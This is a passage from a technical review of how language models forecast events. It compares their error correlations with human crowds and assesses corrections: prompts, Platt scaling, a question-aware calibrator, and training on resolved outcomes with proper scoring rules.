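Forecasters who do know something can also have highly correlated errors without sharing a mistake. Suppose 35% of events happen, and two forecasters give an average of 55% to events that happen and 30% to events that don't. Each one's forecasts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 20 points, independently of the other's. Both have a Brier score of 0.17, and their errors have a correlation of 0.76. These figures are almost the same as Spiro's, even though the two forecasters have nothing in common except being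 surprised by the same events. Averaging the forecasts of any number of such forecasters would not remove the error that comes from this shared surprise.

Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but those come from earlier research, not these questions. Skill alone can also lower the correlation between forecasters' errors. If the two forecasters in the example gave 74% on average to events that happen and 14% to the others, with the same scatter, their Brier scores would be 0.08, about as good as the crowd's, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.48. To find out whether models share more mistakes than people do, researchers would need individual people's forecasts on the same questions. They could then correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Within each group the outcome is constant, so it can't create a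 correlation.

To check whether leakage explains the result, Spiro left out 154 questions that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence. The average correlation hardly changed, at 0.78. But some of those questions were surely just easy, so removing them also makes the models look worse than they are. GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242.

Models may still share many mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same text. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with no clear improvement after the second member. Larger teams did worse, and all 274 bots in the summer tournament together scored −12.08. Shared mistakes would explain why the gains stopped so early, while the larger teams probably did worse because weaker bots joined them. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026)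 describes two groups that added xAI's Grok or a specially trained model to their combinations because its errors were less like those of the other models.

### Human errors by topic

In another study, Spiro tested whether people and models overestimate the probability of the same kinds of events. Spiro sorted the questions by topic and, for each topic, subtracted the share of events that happened from the average forecast. The table shows the difference in percentage points for the models and the Metaculus crowd, on questions resolved before and after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

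| Topic | Questions before / after | Models | Crowd before | Crowd after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

Before ChatGPT, the correlation between the models' column and the crowd's was 0.87. Spiro infers that the models inherited people's biases from their training text. If so, the correlation would be some of the most direct evidence that human and AI forecasts have the same faults, but it is based on five numbers. Leaving out technology, which has 16 questions from before ChatGPT, reduces it to 0.55.

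Shared outcomes are a problem here as well. If a few technologies happened to arrive later than anyone could have expected, both people and models would appear to overestimate technology, whatever their habits. The later results don't rule this out. After ChatGPT, the correlation fell to −0.28. Spiro suggests that forecasters might have learned to correct for AI's overconfidence, but in Spiro's own test the change could easily be chance (p = 0.92). The table gives the models only one figure per topic, and about three-quarters of the questions are from the earlier period. If that figure covers both periods, luck in the earlier outcomes would make the models resemble the earlier crowd and not the later one.

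The comparison is also out of date, because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are from 2024. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 leaned in opposite directions on the same questions about scientific results, so even a well-measured resemblance between GPT-4o and the crowd could not be assumed to hold for the models people use now.

### Whether people have moved towards the models

Spiro's remaining study tested whether the crowd moved towards the three models' later forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. It compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd did move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But it also moved towards the truth, as forecasts tend to when news arrives. After allowing for that, the crowd moved an estimated 0.2 points towards the models for every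 10 points that separated them, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The result's 95% interval extends up to 0.7 points for every 10, so wholesale copying is very unlikely but a small influence is possible. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Detection was also harder because ChatGPT had been available for only two months by February 2023, and the forecasts used to represent its influence came from models that did not exist then.

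Copying has since become more likely, and the two groups have become harder to separate. The Pros now use AI tools for research. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Contests between people and bots are therefore partly contests between two groups that both use language models, and they may share some errors that came from the same model.

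### When a model improves a human forecast

A model that had merely learned people's mistakes could not correct them. Whether adding a model's forecast to a crowd's makes it more accurate is therefore an indirect test of shared errors, and it is also the question that matters to anyone who already has a forecast. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, call the crowd's or market's forecast g and the model's f, and combine them as

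g + λ × (f − g)

where λ is the weight on the model. With y as the outcome, the weight that gives the best Brier score is

λ = − average of (f − g)(g − y) / average of (f − g)²

The numerator measures whether the model tends to forecast below the crowd when the crowd is too high, and above it when the crowd is too low. The formula has no separate term for the model's own accuracy.

A poor forecaster can improve a crowd's forecasts. Suppose a crowd gives 60% to every event in a set, but half of the events are of a kind that happens 70% of the time and the other half are of a kind that happens 50% of the time. A model gives 50% to the first kind and 10% to the second. Its forecasts are much worse than the crowd's but, unlike the crowd's, they distinguish the two kinds. In a weighted average of the two, the best weight on the model is about 0.15, which changes the crowd's forecasts to 58.5%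 and 52.3% and removes about 30% of the crowd's avoidable error.

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether language models could improve existing forecasts on 4,974 questions, using two versions each of GPT-OSS and Llama without access to news. About nine in ten questions came from markets and forecasting crowds, and a statistical model supplied the existing forecasts for the rest. The best language model had a Brier score of 0.0946, 25% worse than the 0.0757 of the existing forecasts after recalibration. Combining all four models with those forecasts, using weights learned only from questions that had already resolved, improved the score to 0.0732, a gain of 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

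So even fairly weak models did not simply repeat the crowd's errors. This counts against the strongest reading of Spiro's topic comparison, that models simply reproduce human bias. But a gain of 3.35% is small, so the models could still share most of the crowd's mistakes while correcting a few.

The models improved some sources' forecasts more than others. The gain on the Brier score was 0.0048 for the forecasting platform INFER and 0.0037 for Manifold, a market that uses play money. For Polymarket, where people bet real money, it was 0.0004 and could have been zero. The number of participants also seems to matter. In the quarter of each source's questions with the fewest traders or forecasters, the combined weight on the models averaged 0.20, compared with 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If a market's forecast is 70% and the models' forecast is 55%, the first weight moves the forecast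 to 67% and the second to 69.6%. Large crowds may already have most of the information that the models could add, although questions with many participants also differ from those with few in other ways.

The evidence that this works on new questions is weaker. On 1,173 later questions that Tiwari and colleagues had set aside, the gain was 0.0023, about the same size as before, but the interval included zero (−0.0004 to 0.0049). They also collected the models' forecasts after the events, so leakage may have exaggerated the models' value.

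Tiwari and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence did not predict which questions it would forecast better than the crowd or market. Predictions based on confidence had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.50, no better than guessing. The model's past record against the same type of forecast, crowd or market, was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.68.

Showing the model the existing forecast beforehand roughly halved the benefit of combining the two, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. The model's forecast presumably moved towards the existing one, which left less disagreement to learn from. Asking for a model's forecast before mentioning the market price should therefore give a more useful second opinion.

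## Correcting models by instructions and ways of asking

The easiest way to correct a model's forecasts is to change the prompt, which requires no access to the model's parameters and no record of its past forecasts. Researchers have tried warning models about a bias, telling them to start from base rates, asking for several estimates, and telling them to ignore information they already have.

### A warning about optimism

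Cho and Koshiyama tested a warning on GPT-5.4, which had an OptimismBench score of +10.0. They told the model that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0% (3.6 points before rounding), and its score stayed positive. Comparing this drop with the original score, they conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias.

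This compares two different scales. The score is P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so if both probabilities fell by 3.6 points, the score would fall by 7.2, to about +3. If GPT-5.4 had instead followed the instruction, it would have lowered its probabilities of success and raised its probabilities of failure, and equal changes would have left the score the same. The single average doesn't show which of these happened. It also can't cover both kinds of question equally, since a score of +10 means that the two probabilities average 55%.

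Lowering both probabilities by the same amount would reduce yes-bias but not optimism. GPT-5.4's two averages already implied a 49% chance of success, and subtracting 3.6 points from both does not change that figure. The warning was about a fault that GPT-5.4 did not clearly have, and any improvement in its consistency would be a side effect.

On questions with outcomes, a uniform drop helps only if the forecasts were too high to begin with. Lowering every forecast by d changes the Brier score by

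d² − 2dm

where m is the average forecast minus the share of events that happen. A drop of 3.6 points improves the score by 0.006 if the forecasts are 10 points too high on average, and worsens it by 0.001 if they have no directional bias. The break-even point is a bias of 1.8 points. Even when the drop helps, it also lowers the forecasts that were already right or too low. Without outcomes, nobody can say whether 46.0% was closer to the truth than 49.5%.

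### Additions to a forecasting prompt

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared a basic prompt with 37 altered versions, most of which added one instruction. The basic prompt gave the question and asked for a probability, without providing any news. They tested the prompts on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Claude 3.5, using 100 ForecastBench questions about real events. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

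The table shows selected results. A negative change means a better Brier score than with the basic prompt, and an asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested.

| Added instruction | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change, simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – | – |
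| Say how often it would happen in similar cases | 42.7% | 15.2 | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the base rate | 42.8% | 15.9 | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| State a general principle first | 45.5% | 15.1 | −0.011 | −0.015* |
| Reason step by step | 43.5% | 17.2 | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 45.8% | 13.7 | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 | +0.030* | +0.025* |
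| Propose several answers and select the best | 47.0% | 17.5 | +0.033* | +0.028* |

The two prompts about base rates helped slightly, but the gains were significant only in the simpler analysis, which treats about 390 forecasts as independent although they concern only 100 events. In the main analysis, which accounts for the shared questions, no prompt was reliably better than the basic one. Offering the model a tip or saying that the forecast mattered for someone's career made no detectable difference.

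The Bayesian prompt clearly worsened forecasts in both analyses. It told models to begin with a prior probability and update it on specific information. This is sound advice, but Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it. The wider spread of the forecasts, whose standard deviation rose from 18.5 to 25.0 points, fits this explanation. If the extra variation had been pure noise, it would have worsened the Brier score by 0.250² − 0.185² = 0.028, which is close to the observed change. Step-by-step reasoning also raised the standard deviation, to 22.1 points, but the Brier score improved, so some of that variation must have been informative.

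Models can follow Bayesian steps when they are given the numbers. In a small pilot with only four problems per condition, Jhang gave GPT-4o-mini short stories containing a base rate and the accuracy of a piece of evidence. Its average error was 10.9 percentage points when it answered directly and 6.4 when it first wrote down the starting probability and then the shift due to the evidence. A question about next month's news includes neither a base rate nor the accuracy of the evidence, so the model has to make up both.

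In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising instructions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Asking for a base rate and then for step-by-step reasoning left the Brier score unchanged to three decimal places in the main analysis. The only significant effect came from a prompt written by superforecasters, which worsened the score by 0.023. That prompt asked for the odds of the event, then for new odds under two or three imagined conditions, and finally for an overall judgement.

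### Automated searches for a better prompt

Metaculus has used a program to search for good prompts. In June 2025 Wilson had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 25 prompts, tried each on 112 open questions, and generated new ones by altering and combining the best five, until the program had tested 100. Wilson then tested the best prompts on 230 other questions. GPT-4.1's score rose from 15.0 to 21.5. Always answering 50% would score 0, and the maximum was 38.8. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.1 with its best new prompt, lower than the 20.3 it scored with its ordinary prompt. The prompts developed for GPT-4.1 also did worse than the ordinary one on Claude Sonnet 4.

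Wilson's scores measure closeness to the Metaculus crowd's forecast, because the questions were still open. A prompt would therefore score better if it taught a model to share the crowd's biases than if it corrected them. According to Metaculus, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.8 points per question with its optimised prompt in the autumn 2025 tournament, compared with 4.7 with the ordinary prompt. One possible explanation for the lower score is that the crowd's forecasts were out of date.

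The ordinary prompt already stated that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. These experiments therefore measure what a new prompt adds to that correction.

Wilson looked quickly through the results and noticed that prompts with "Bayesian" in their names tended to do worse than the ordinary prompt, but warned readers not to rely on this. Metaculus reports the same pattern in its second prompt experiment. Both observations come from small samples, but they agree with Schoenegger and colleagues' result.

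### Why a figure can work where a warning fails

A warning indicates which way a model should move its forecast but not how far. Suppose a model gives a start-up a 30% chance of getting funding from an investor. Given the investor's funding rate, the model can lower its forecast by 20 points if the investor funds 10% of applicants, or raise it by 20 points if the investor funds half. A warning about optimism would push the forecast down in both cases and wouldn't specify the amount.

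This explains why the OptimismBench models stopped contradicting themselves when the scenario stated the probability. However, those items test little more than reading, because the stated figure was the answer. A real forecaster also has to decide whether the figure fits the case. The Claude Opus agent that gave a 95% probability to new EU sanctions had a base rate, but the circumstances that produced that rate had changed.

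Asking a model to start from a base rate helps less than giving it one. The models in Schoenegger and colleagues' trial could not search, so the instruction could only make them use frequencies they had already learned, and the gains were small. A bot with web access can look up the base rate, which gives it new information.

Surveys of bot makers give mixed evidence on whether calculating base rates helps. After its autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus received answers from 39 bot makers, including 29 prize winners. Among the winners, bots that calculated base rates rigorously tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.38. About six of the top 15 did so, compared with one of the other 14. After the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found a correlation of 0.02 across 41 bots. Chance could explain the difference between the two surveys. Bot makers also chose their own methods, so careful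 builders may have been more likely to calculate base rates.

A short instruction can fully explain how to avoid some biases, but not others. *CogBias* tested prompts against several kinds of bias in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. For the tendency to choose the first option in a list, the prompts improved the measure of independence from order by 40.5%. For judgement biases, such as anchoring and neglect of base rates, they reduced accuracy by 4.4%. A model can directly follow an instruction to ignore the order of the options, but a model warned about an anchor still has to work out what it would have answered without it.

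The paper calculates these effects by comparing a "neutral" condition with a "biased" one, not with the models' ordinary prompts. Part of the 40.5% may therefore come from the biased condition increasing the bias. *CogBias* also reduced bias by 26% to 32% by changing the models' internal activations directly, which lets researchers set the size of the correction. In Qwen, however, the correction for judgement biases lowered scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 percentage points.

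### Warnings given to people

The closest human equivalent that measured probabilities is the Good Judgment Project's training course, which warned volunteers about overconfidence and roughly halved it among those working alone. Their average confidence in the most likely outcome was 1.4 percentage points lower than without the course. The caution about overconfidence in Schoenegger and colleagues' trial did not lower the models' confidence, which averaged 63.4% on the same measure with the basic prompt and 63.7% with the caution.

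However, the course also taught forecasting methods and showed people how large their error was, so its success isn't evidence that a warning alone works on people. The models' forecasts were already close to 50%, so the models may have failed to respond because they were not overconfident.

### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several estimates from the same person can improve accuracy, according to research that Jhang cites. Jhang tested whether the same holds when a model gives five estimates in one answer, assigns each a weight, and uses the weighted average. In one example, the model had to estimate the probability that a keen birdwatcher was a long-haul lorry driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% when asked directly. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and averaged 1.9%.

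Asking models for five estimates did not reliably remove biases. Jhang registered 45 tests in advance, some of them on other questions, and 11 confirmed an effect. Ten of these effects were smaller than the minimum Jhang had set as worth caring about. The only clearly large effect made answers worse. When GPT-OSS-120B was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, asking for five estimates moved its answers about 10 points further from 100%. Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers moved about 4 points closer.

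Asking for five estimates also changed anchoring in opposite directions in different models. On Jhang's anchoring index, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.04 to 0.20. The five-estimate format also weakened the influence of informed advice on GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though such advice is a good reason to change a forecast. A method that makes a model less responsive in general will reduce some biases but also make the model discard useful evidence.

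A later experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. Asking for weights increased the average error by 2.8 percentage points on problems with base rates and by 2.1 on problems that described the same facts as successes or failures. Using the weights instead of a simple average of the same five estimates changed the results by less than 0.1 points. The added error therefore arose while the model was producing the estimates, and a better averaging formula would not have removed it.

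The worst-performing prompt in Schoenegger and colleagues' main analysis asked for several estimates in one answer. A model writes its second estimate with the first still in its context, whereas a person asked again weeks later may have forgotten their first. Five estimates in one answer may therefore contain little more information than one. Separate runs avoid this problem, although they can still share the same mistakes.

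### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The fake date tests showed that models don't fully obey an instruction to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured how far this pretended ignorance falls short of real ignorance. They gave nine models 201 Metaculus questions that resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff and 276 that resolved after every model's cutoff. Each model answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

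If the instruction worked fully, the models would do about equally well on both sets. It closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, compared with 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data run to roughly the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data end in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both models, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 against GPT-5.1's 0.21. Its advantage on the 2024 questions therefore probably came from memorized training data.

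Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not close the gap that remained with the date instruction in place. The gap grew slightly when the models reasoned in writing, from 0.064 to 0.067 for ordinary models and from 0.086 to 0.097 for models trained to reason. Yet about 98% of the written arguments did not refer to anything after the date, so someone checking them for leaks would have passed nearly all of them.

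An instruction to ignore something can also make a model overcorrect, as happened slightly in Jhang's hindsight test, where the model had one identifiable sentence to disregard. What a model has learned in training, however, affects its forecasts in ways that neither the model nor the user can list, so the model cannot determine how much to correct for them.

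## Correcting models by recalibration and training

A prompt can tell a model which way to move its forecasts, but past outcomes can also show how far to move them. If a model's 70% forecasts have come true 80% of the time, someone can raise its next 70% forecast to 80%. Recalibration uses a fixed formula to make such changes after the model has given its forecast. Training on outcomes instead changes the model's parameters so that it gives different forecasts.

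### Platt scaling step by step

Platt scaling turns the recalibration line from a measurement into a correction. It converts a forecast to log odds, multiplies them by a slope a, adds an intercept b and converts the result back into a probability. With a slope of 1.73 and no intercept, a 70% forecast has log odds of 0.85, which become 1.47, or 81%. Without an intercept, the calculation simplifies to

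new forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Any slope above 1 then extremises the forecasts, meaning it moves them away from 50%. Alur and colleagues show that this formula is the same as the one Baron and colleagues used on groups of people, if the forecasts are first averaged in log odds.

The correction improves the Brier score only if events happen at a rate above the midpoint between the old forecast and the new, bolder one.

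| Forecast | After a slope of 1.73 | Events must happen more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | – |
| 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 70% | 81% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 97% |

If events forecast at 70% happen 81% of the time, the correction improves the forecasts' average score by 0.013. If they happen 70% of the time, it worsens the score by 0.013, and if they happen 60% of the time, by 0.035. Alur and colleagues write that such corrections help only when the original forecast is on the correct side of 50%. This is true of each single event, but a group of forecasts can be mostly on the correct side and still score worse after the correction, as happens when events forecast at 70% occur 72% of the time.

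A slope alone also can't remove a yes-bias. A model that gives 60% to events that happen half the time would give them 67% after the correction. Removing the bias takes a negative intercept, which lowers every forecast's log odds by the same amount.

Extremising is riskier still under a logarithmic score like the one Metaculus uses. Raising a forecast from 95% to 99.4% gains about 4.5 points if the event happens and loses about 211 if it doesn't, so one miss cancels the gains from 46 successes. This may be why many bot makers instead cap their forecasts at a maximum and minimum. In Metaculus's survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of prize winners capped their forecasts, and they tended to score higher than the other winners.

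### The correction in the AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues tested several formulas on 498 ForecastBench questions. The uncorrected forecasts, each an average of ten runs, had a Brier score of 0.1140.

| Correction | Slope chosen in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
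| Straight line on probabilities | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The slope chosen in advance was √3 (about 1.73), which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022 for combined forecasts. For the middle column, Alur and colleagues corrected each forecast with a formula fitted to all the other questions. For the last column, they fitted the formulas to questions published by Halawi and colleagues. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It can follow almost any shape within that limit, but it needs more data and overfits more.

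The fixed slope of √3 did nearly as well as the one fitted on the same benchmark. A slope fitted on a different set of real forecasting questions achieved only a little over half of that gain. The success of √3 is therefore weak evidence that it would help other systems. It worked here because the forecasts were too cautious, and it would have made overconfident ones worse.

Part of the gain may also come from the supervising agent, which runs extra searches where the ten runs disagree and improved the score to 0.1125 without any formula. Alur and colleagues report 0.1076 both for Platt scaling of the simple average and for the complete system, which includes the supervisor. If the corrected forecasts in the table also include the supervisor's work, the formula itself improved the score by 0.0049 instead of 0.0064.

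### Hedging or averaging

Alur and colleagues attribute the excessive caution to hedging and give two examples from OpenAI's o3. One question was whether an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. The model put the historical rate at 61%, started from 62% and lowered its forecast to 60%. The other was whether César Cielo would keep his world record in the 50-metre freestyle for another month. The model calculated a weekly risk of the record being broken that implied a chance above 99% that he would keep it, but forecast 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns".

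These hedges are small. Undoing the first would add two points, whereas a slope of 1.73 adds seven. The system scored best with a slope of 2.27, which raises a 60% forecast to 72%.

The best slope for the superforecasters' medians was 1.72. Superforecasters were not trained to sound like a cautious assistant, so their slope needs a different explanation. One explanation is averaging, because people in a group hold different information. The system's forecasts are also averages, so averaging could account for some of its slope of 2.27.

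The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much averaging raises the slope. Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. With ten runs, that gain equals nine-tenths of the variance between runs of the same question, so the runs typically differed by about 7 percentage points. Averaging reduces the variance of the forecasts but doesn't change their covariance with outcomes, so on the probability scale the slope rises by the same factor as the variance falls. If the averaged forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, their variance is 0.090, compared with 0.094 for single runs, and averaging raises the slope by about 5%. The effect may be somewhat larger in log odds, but it is far too small to take a slope from 1 to 2.27.

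By this estimate, nearly all of the underconfidence was already present in the single runs. That is consistent with hedging, but also with leakage, which makes cautious forecasts look too cautious. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained later information. Averaging probably explains more of the underconfidence among superforecasters, who share much less of their research than ten copies of one model do, so two similar slopes can have different causes.

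### The same formula on other systems

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The gain on yes/no questions is two and a half times the AIA Forecaster's, perhaps because many of the bots had simpler designs and more to correct.

Murphy found that Platt scaling improved Kimi K2.5's forecasts by 0.7 points on the 0-to-100 version of the Brier score when the model saw the crowd's forecast, and by 1.5 points when it did not. For a system that scores around 70, 1.5 points correspond to about 0.009 on the ordinary Brier score. A version with a separate intercept for each source of questions did slightly better, with gains of 1.0 and 1.8 points. Neither version clearly helped Gemini 3.1 Pro.

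The direction of the correction needed can also change. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The raw forecasts were overconfident, so the AIA Forecaster's slope would have made them worse. Platt scaling fitted to earlier questions from the same two sources improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 and its calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034.

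Dai and colleagues then applied the fitted formulas to 3,208 questions from another prediction market, Kalshi. For the open model Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling raised the calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148 and worsened the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the calibration error rose from 0.116 to 0.146.

The formula may have learned to lower forecasts and then lowered them too far on Kalshi, where the answers were probably much more evenly divided than on Metaculus and Polymarket. On those two platforms, the corrected Qwen3-32B forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 83% of questions, even though the model ranked events poorly, with an AUC of 0.66. This would happen if around four-fifths of the questions had the same answer, presumably no. On Kalshi, the share on the right side of 50% was only 60%. Dai and colleagues also fed the probability itself into the formula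 instead of its log odds, which gives the correction a different shape and may have added to the problem.

### A calibrator that reads the question

Platt scaling gives every 70% forecast the same correction, whatever the question. Dai and colleagues' Beta-Bernoulli calibrator also takes the question's wording into account. It is a small language model, with one billion parameters, that receives the question and another model's forecast. It outputs a distribution over the possible values of the event's probability, built from five beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

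The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide a distribution should be. Two distributions centred on 60%, one narrow and one wide, both give the event a 60% probability, so they score equally whatever happens. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match human forecasts. For Metaculus, they used the distribution of individual forecasts on each question, and for Polymarket, they used the movement of the price over time.

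| Forecasts for Claude Sonnet 4 | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Average of three runs | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.736 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.732 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |

Platt scaling alone achieved most of the improvement in the Brier score. The calibrator improved the score further and also raised the AUC, which Platt scaling can't do because it never changes the order of the forecasts. The calibrator still helped after the move to Kalshi, where it lowered Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.059.

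Some of the calibrator's success has little to do with the model it corrects. When Dai and colleagues gave it only the question, without Claude's forecast, it scored 0.140, better than Claude's 0.146 (lower is better). It was worse than Claude at ranking events by likelihood, with an AUC of 0.650, but it had learned from 7,824 resolved questions how often various kinds of events happen. Much of the apparent improvement in a model's judgement may therefore come from supplying base rates. Even the best corrected score was about twice the human crowd's 0.061.

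Forecasts with a wide distribution also tended to have larger errors, but the confidence that models stated in words did not reliably indicate their errors.

### Training on resolved events

Training on outcomes requires thousands of questions that have already resolved, each paired with news from before a cutoff date. In Turtel and colleagues' version, the model answers each question eight times, giving its reasoning and a probability each time. A program scores each probability against the outcome, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the answers that scored better than the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely.

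Suppose four answers give an event a 20% chance, four give it 40%, and it doesn't happen. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the answers earn −0.04 and −0.16, and the average is −0.10. The program reinforces the 20% answers by 0.06 and discourages the 40% answers by the same amount. If the true chance was 40%, this update is in the wrong direction, but over many similar questions the updates favour the true probability because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

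A common variant of this method breaks that guarantee by dividing each reward by the standard deviation within the group, so that every question counts about equally. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training then pushes forecasts toward a distorted target, in which each outcome's probability is divided by how much the scores vary when that outcome occurs.

For a yes/no question and the Brier score, if the answers scatter narrowly around a forecast p and the true chance is q, the odds of the distorted target are roughly

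q/(1 − q) × p/(1 − p)

A model that correctly forecasts 30% has odds of 0.43, and the target's odds are 0.43² = 0.18, a probability of about 16%. Once the model reaches 16%, the target is lower still. Training keeps moving forecasts for unlikely events towards 0% and for likely ones towards 100%, which makes the model overconfident even though the reward favours honest forecasts. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability between options. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, dividing by the standard deviation worsened the scores of the probabilities but hardly changed how often the top choice was right. Turtel and colleagues left the division out.

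### Five scoring rules as rewards

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions, using five proper scoring rules as rewards, and tested it on 965 others. Honest probabilities score best in the long run under all five rules, but the rules differ in how much they penalise errors in different parts of the probability scale. The last three columns of the table show how much of the improvement came from less bias, less noise and more information, according to the statistical model of Satopää and colleagues. Each figure is a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score, and a negative figure means that the component got worse.

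| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Bias | Noise | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Weighted to low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
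| Weighted to around 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

The scoring rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% improved calibration the least. It scores forecasts of 5% and 15% almost the same, so it provides little incentive to correct errors in the range where most of these events belong.

The small differences between the logarithmic and Brier rewards are partly due to chance. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both trainings with three random starting points, the logarithmic reward had the slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 compared with 0.1662, and the average AUCs were identical. The Brier reward still added more information, and the logarithmic reward still reduced bias and noise more. Someone who acts on a single forecast may therefore prefer the logarithmic reward, while the Brier-trained model's extra noise matters less to someone who averages several.

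### How much is the base rate

Only 27.0% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events happened. A model that started with a yes-bias could improve a lot just by learning to give lower probabilities, and the trained models did give low ones much more often.

That can't be the whole explanation. Answering 27% to every test question would give a Brier score of 0.204, worse than even the untrained model's 0.186. The gap between a model's average forecast and the share of events that happen can't exceed its calibration error, which was 11 points here. If that whole error were a lean towards yes, lowering every forecast by 11 points would improve the Brier score by 0.110² = 0.012. The Brier-trained model improved by 0.021, so a uniform drop could account for at most 57% of its gain.

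The statistical model gives a similar result, with lower bias accounting for 58% of the Brier-trained model's improvement and 61% of the log-trained model's. Both estimates suggest that a little more than half of the improvement could come from lowering forecasts in general. An intercept fitted to the same 7,076 questions could probably have achieved that part with very little computation. An intercept could not have raised the AUC, but the rise was modest, from 0.725 to about 0.74 on average over the repeated runs.

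A base rate learned in training can also mislead. Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind Turtel and colleagues' study, had earlier trained a version of Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions written from news articles, with the logarithmic score as the reward. Dai and colleagues found that this training improved the Brier score on Metaculus and Polymarket questions from 0.158 to 0.137. On Kalshi questions, it worsened the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.258 and raised the calibration error to 0.159, higher than after Platt scaling. The failure isn't inevitable, because OpenForecaster-8B, another model trained on outcomes, did better on Kalshi than the Qwen3-8B model it started from. Its training included 52,000 open-ended questions, which have no yes or no answer, so the model couldn't learn a yes/no base rate from them.

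### Training compared with a formula

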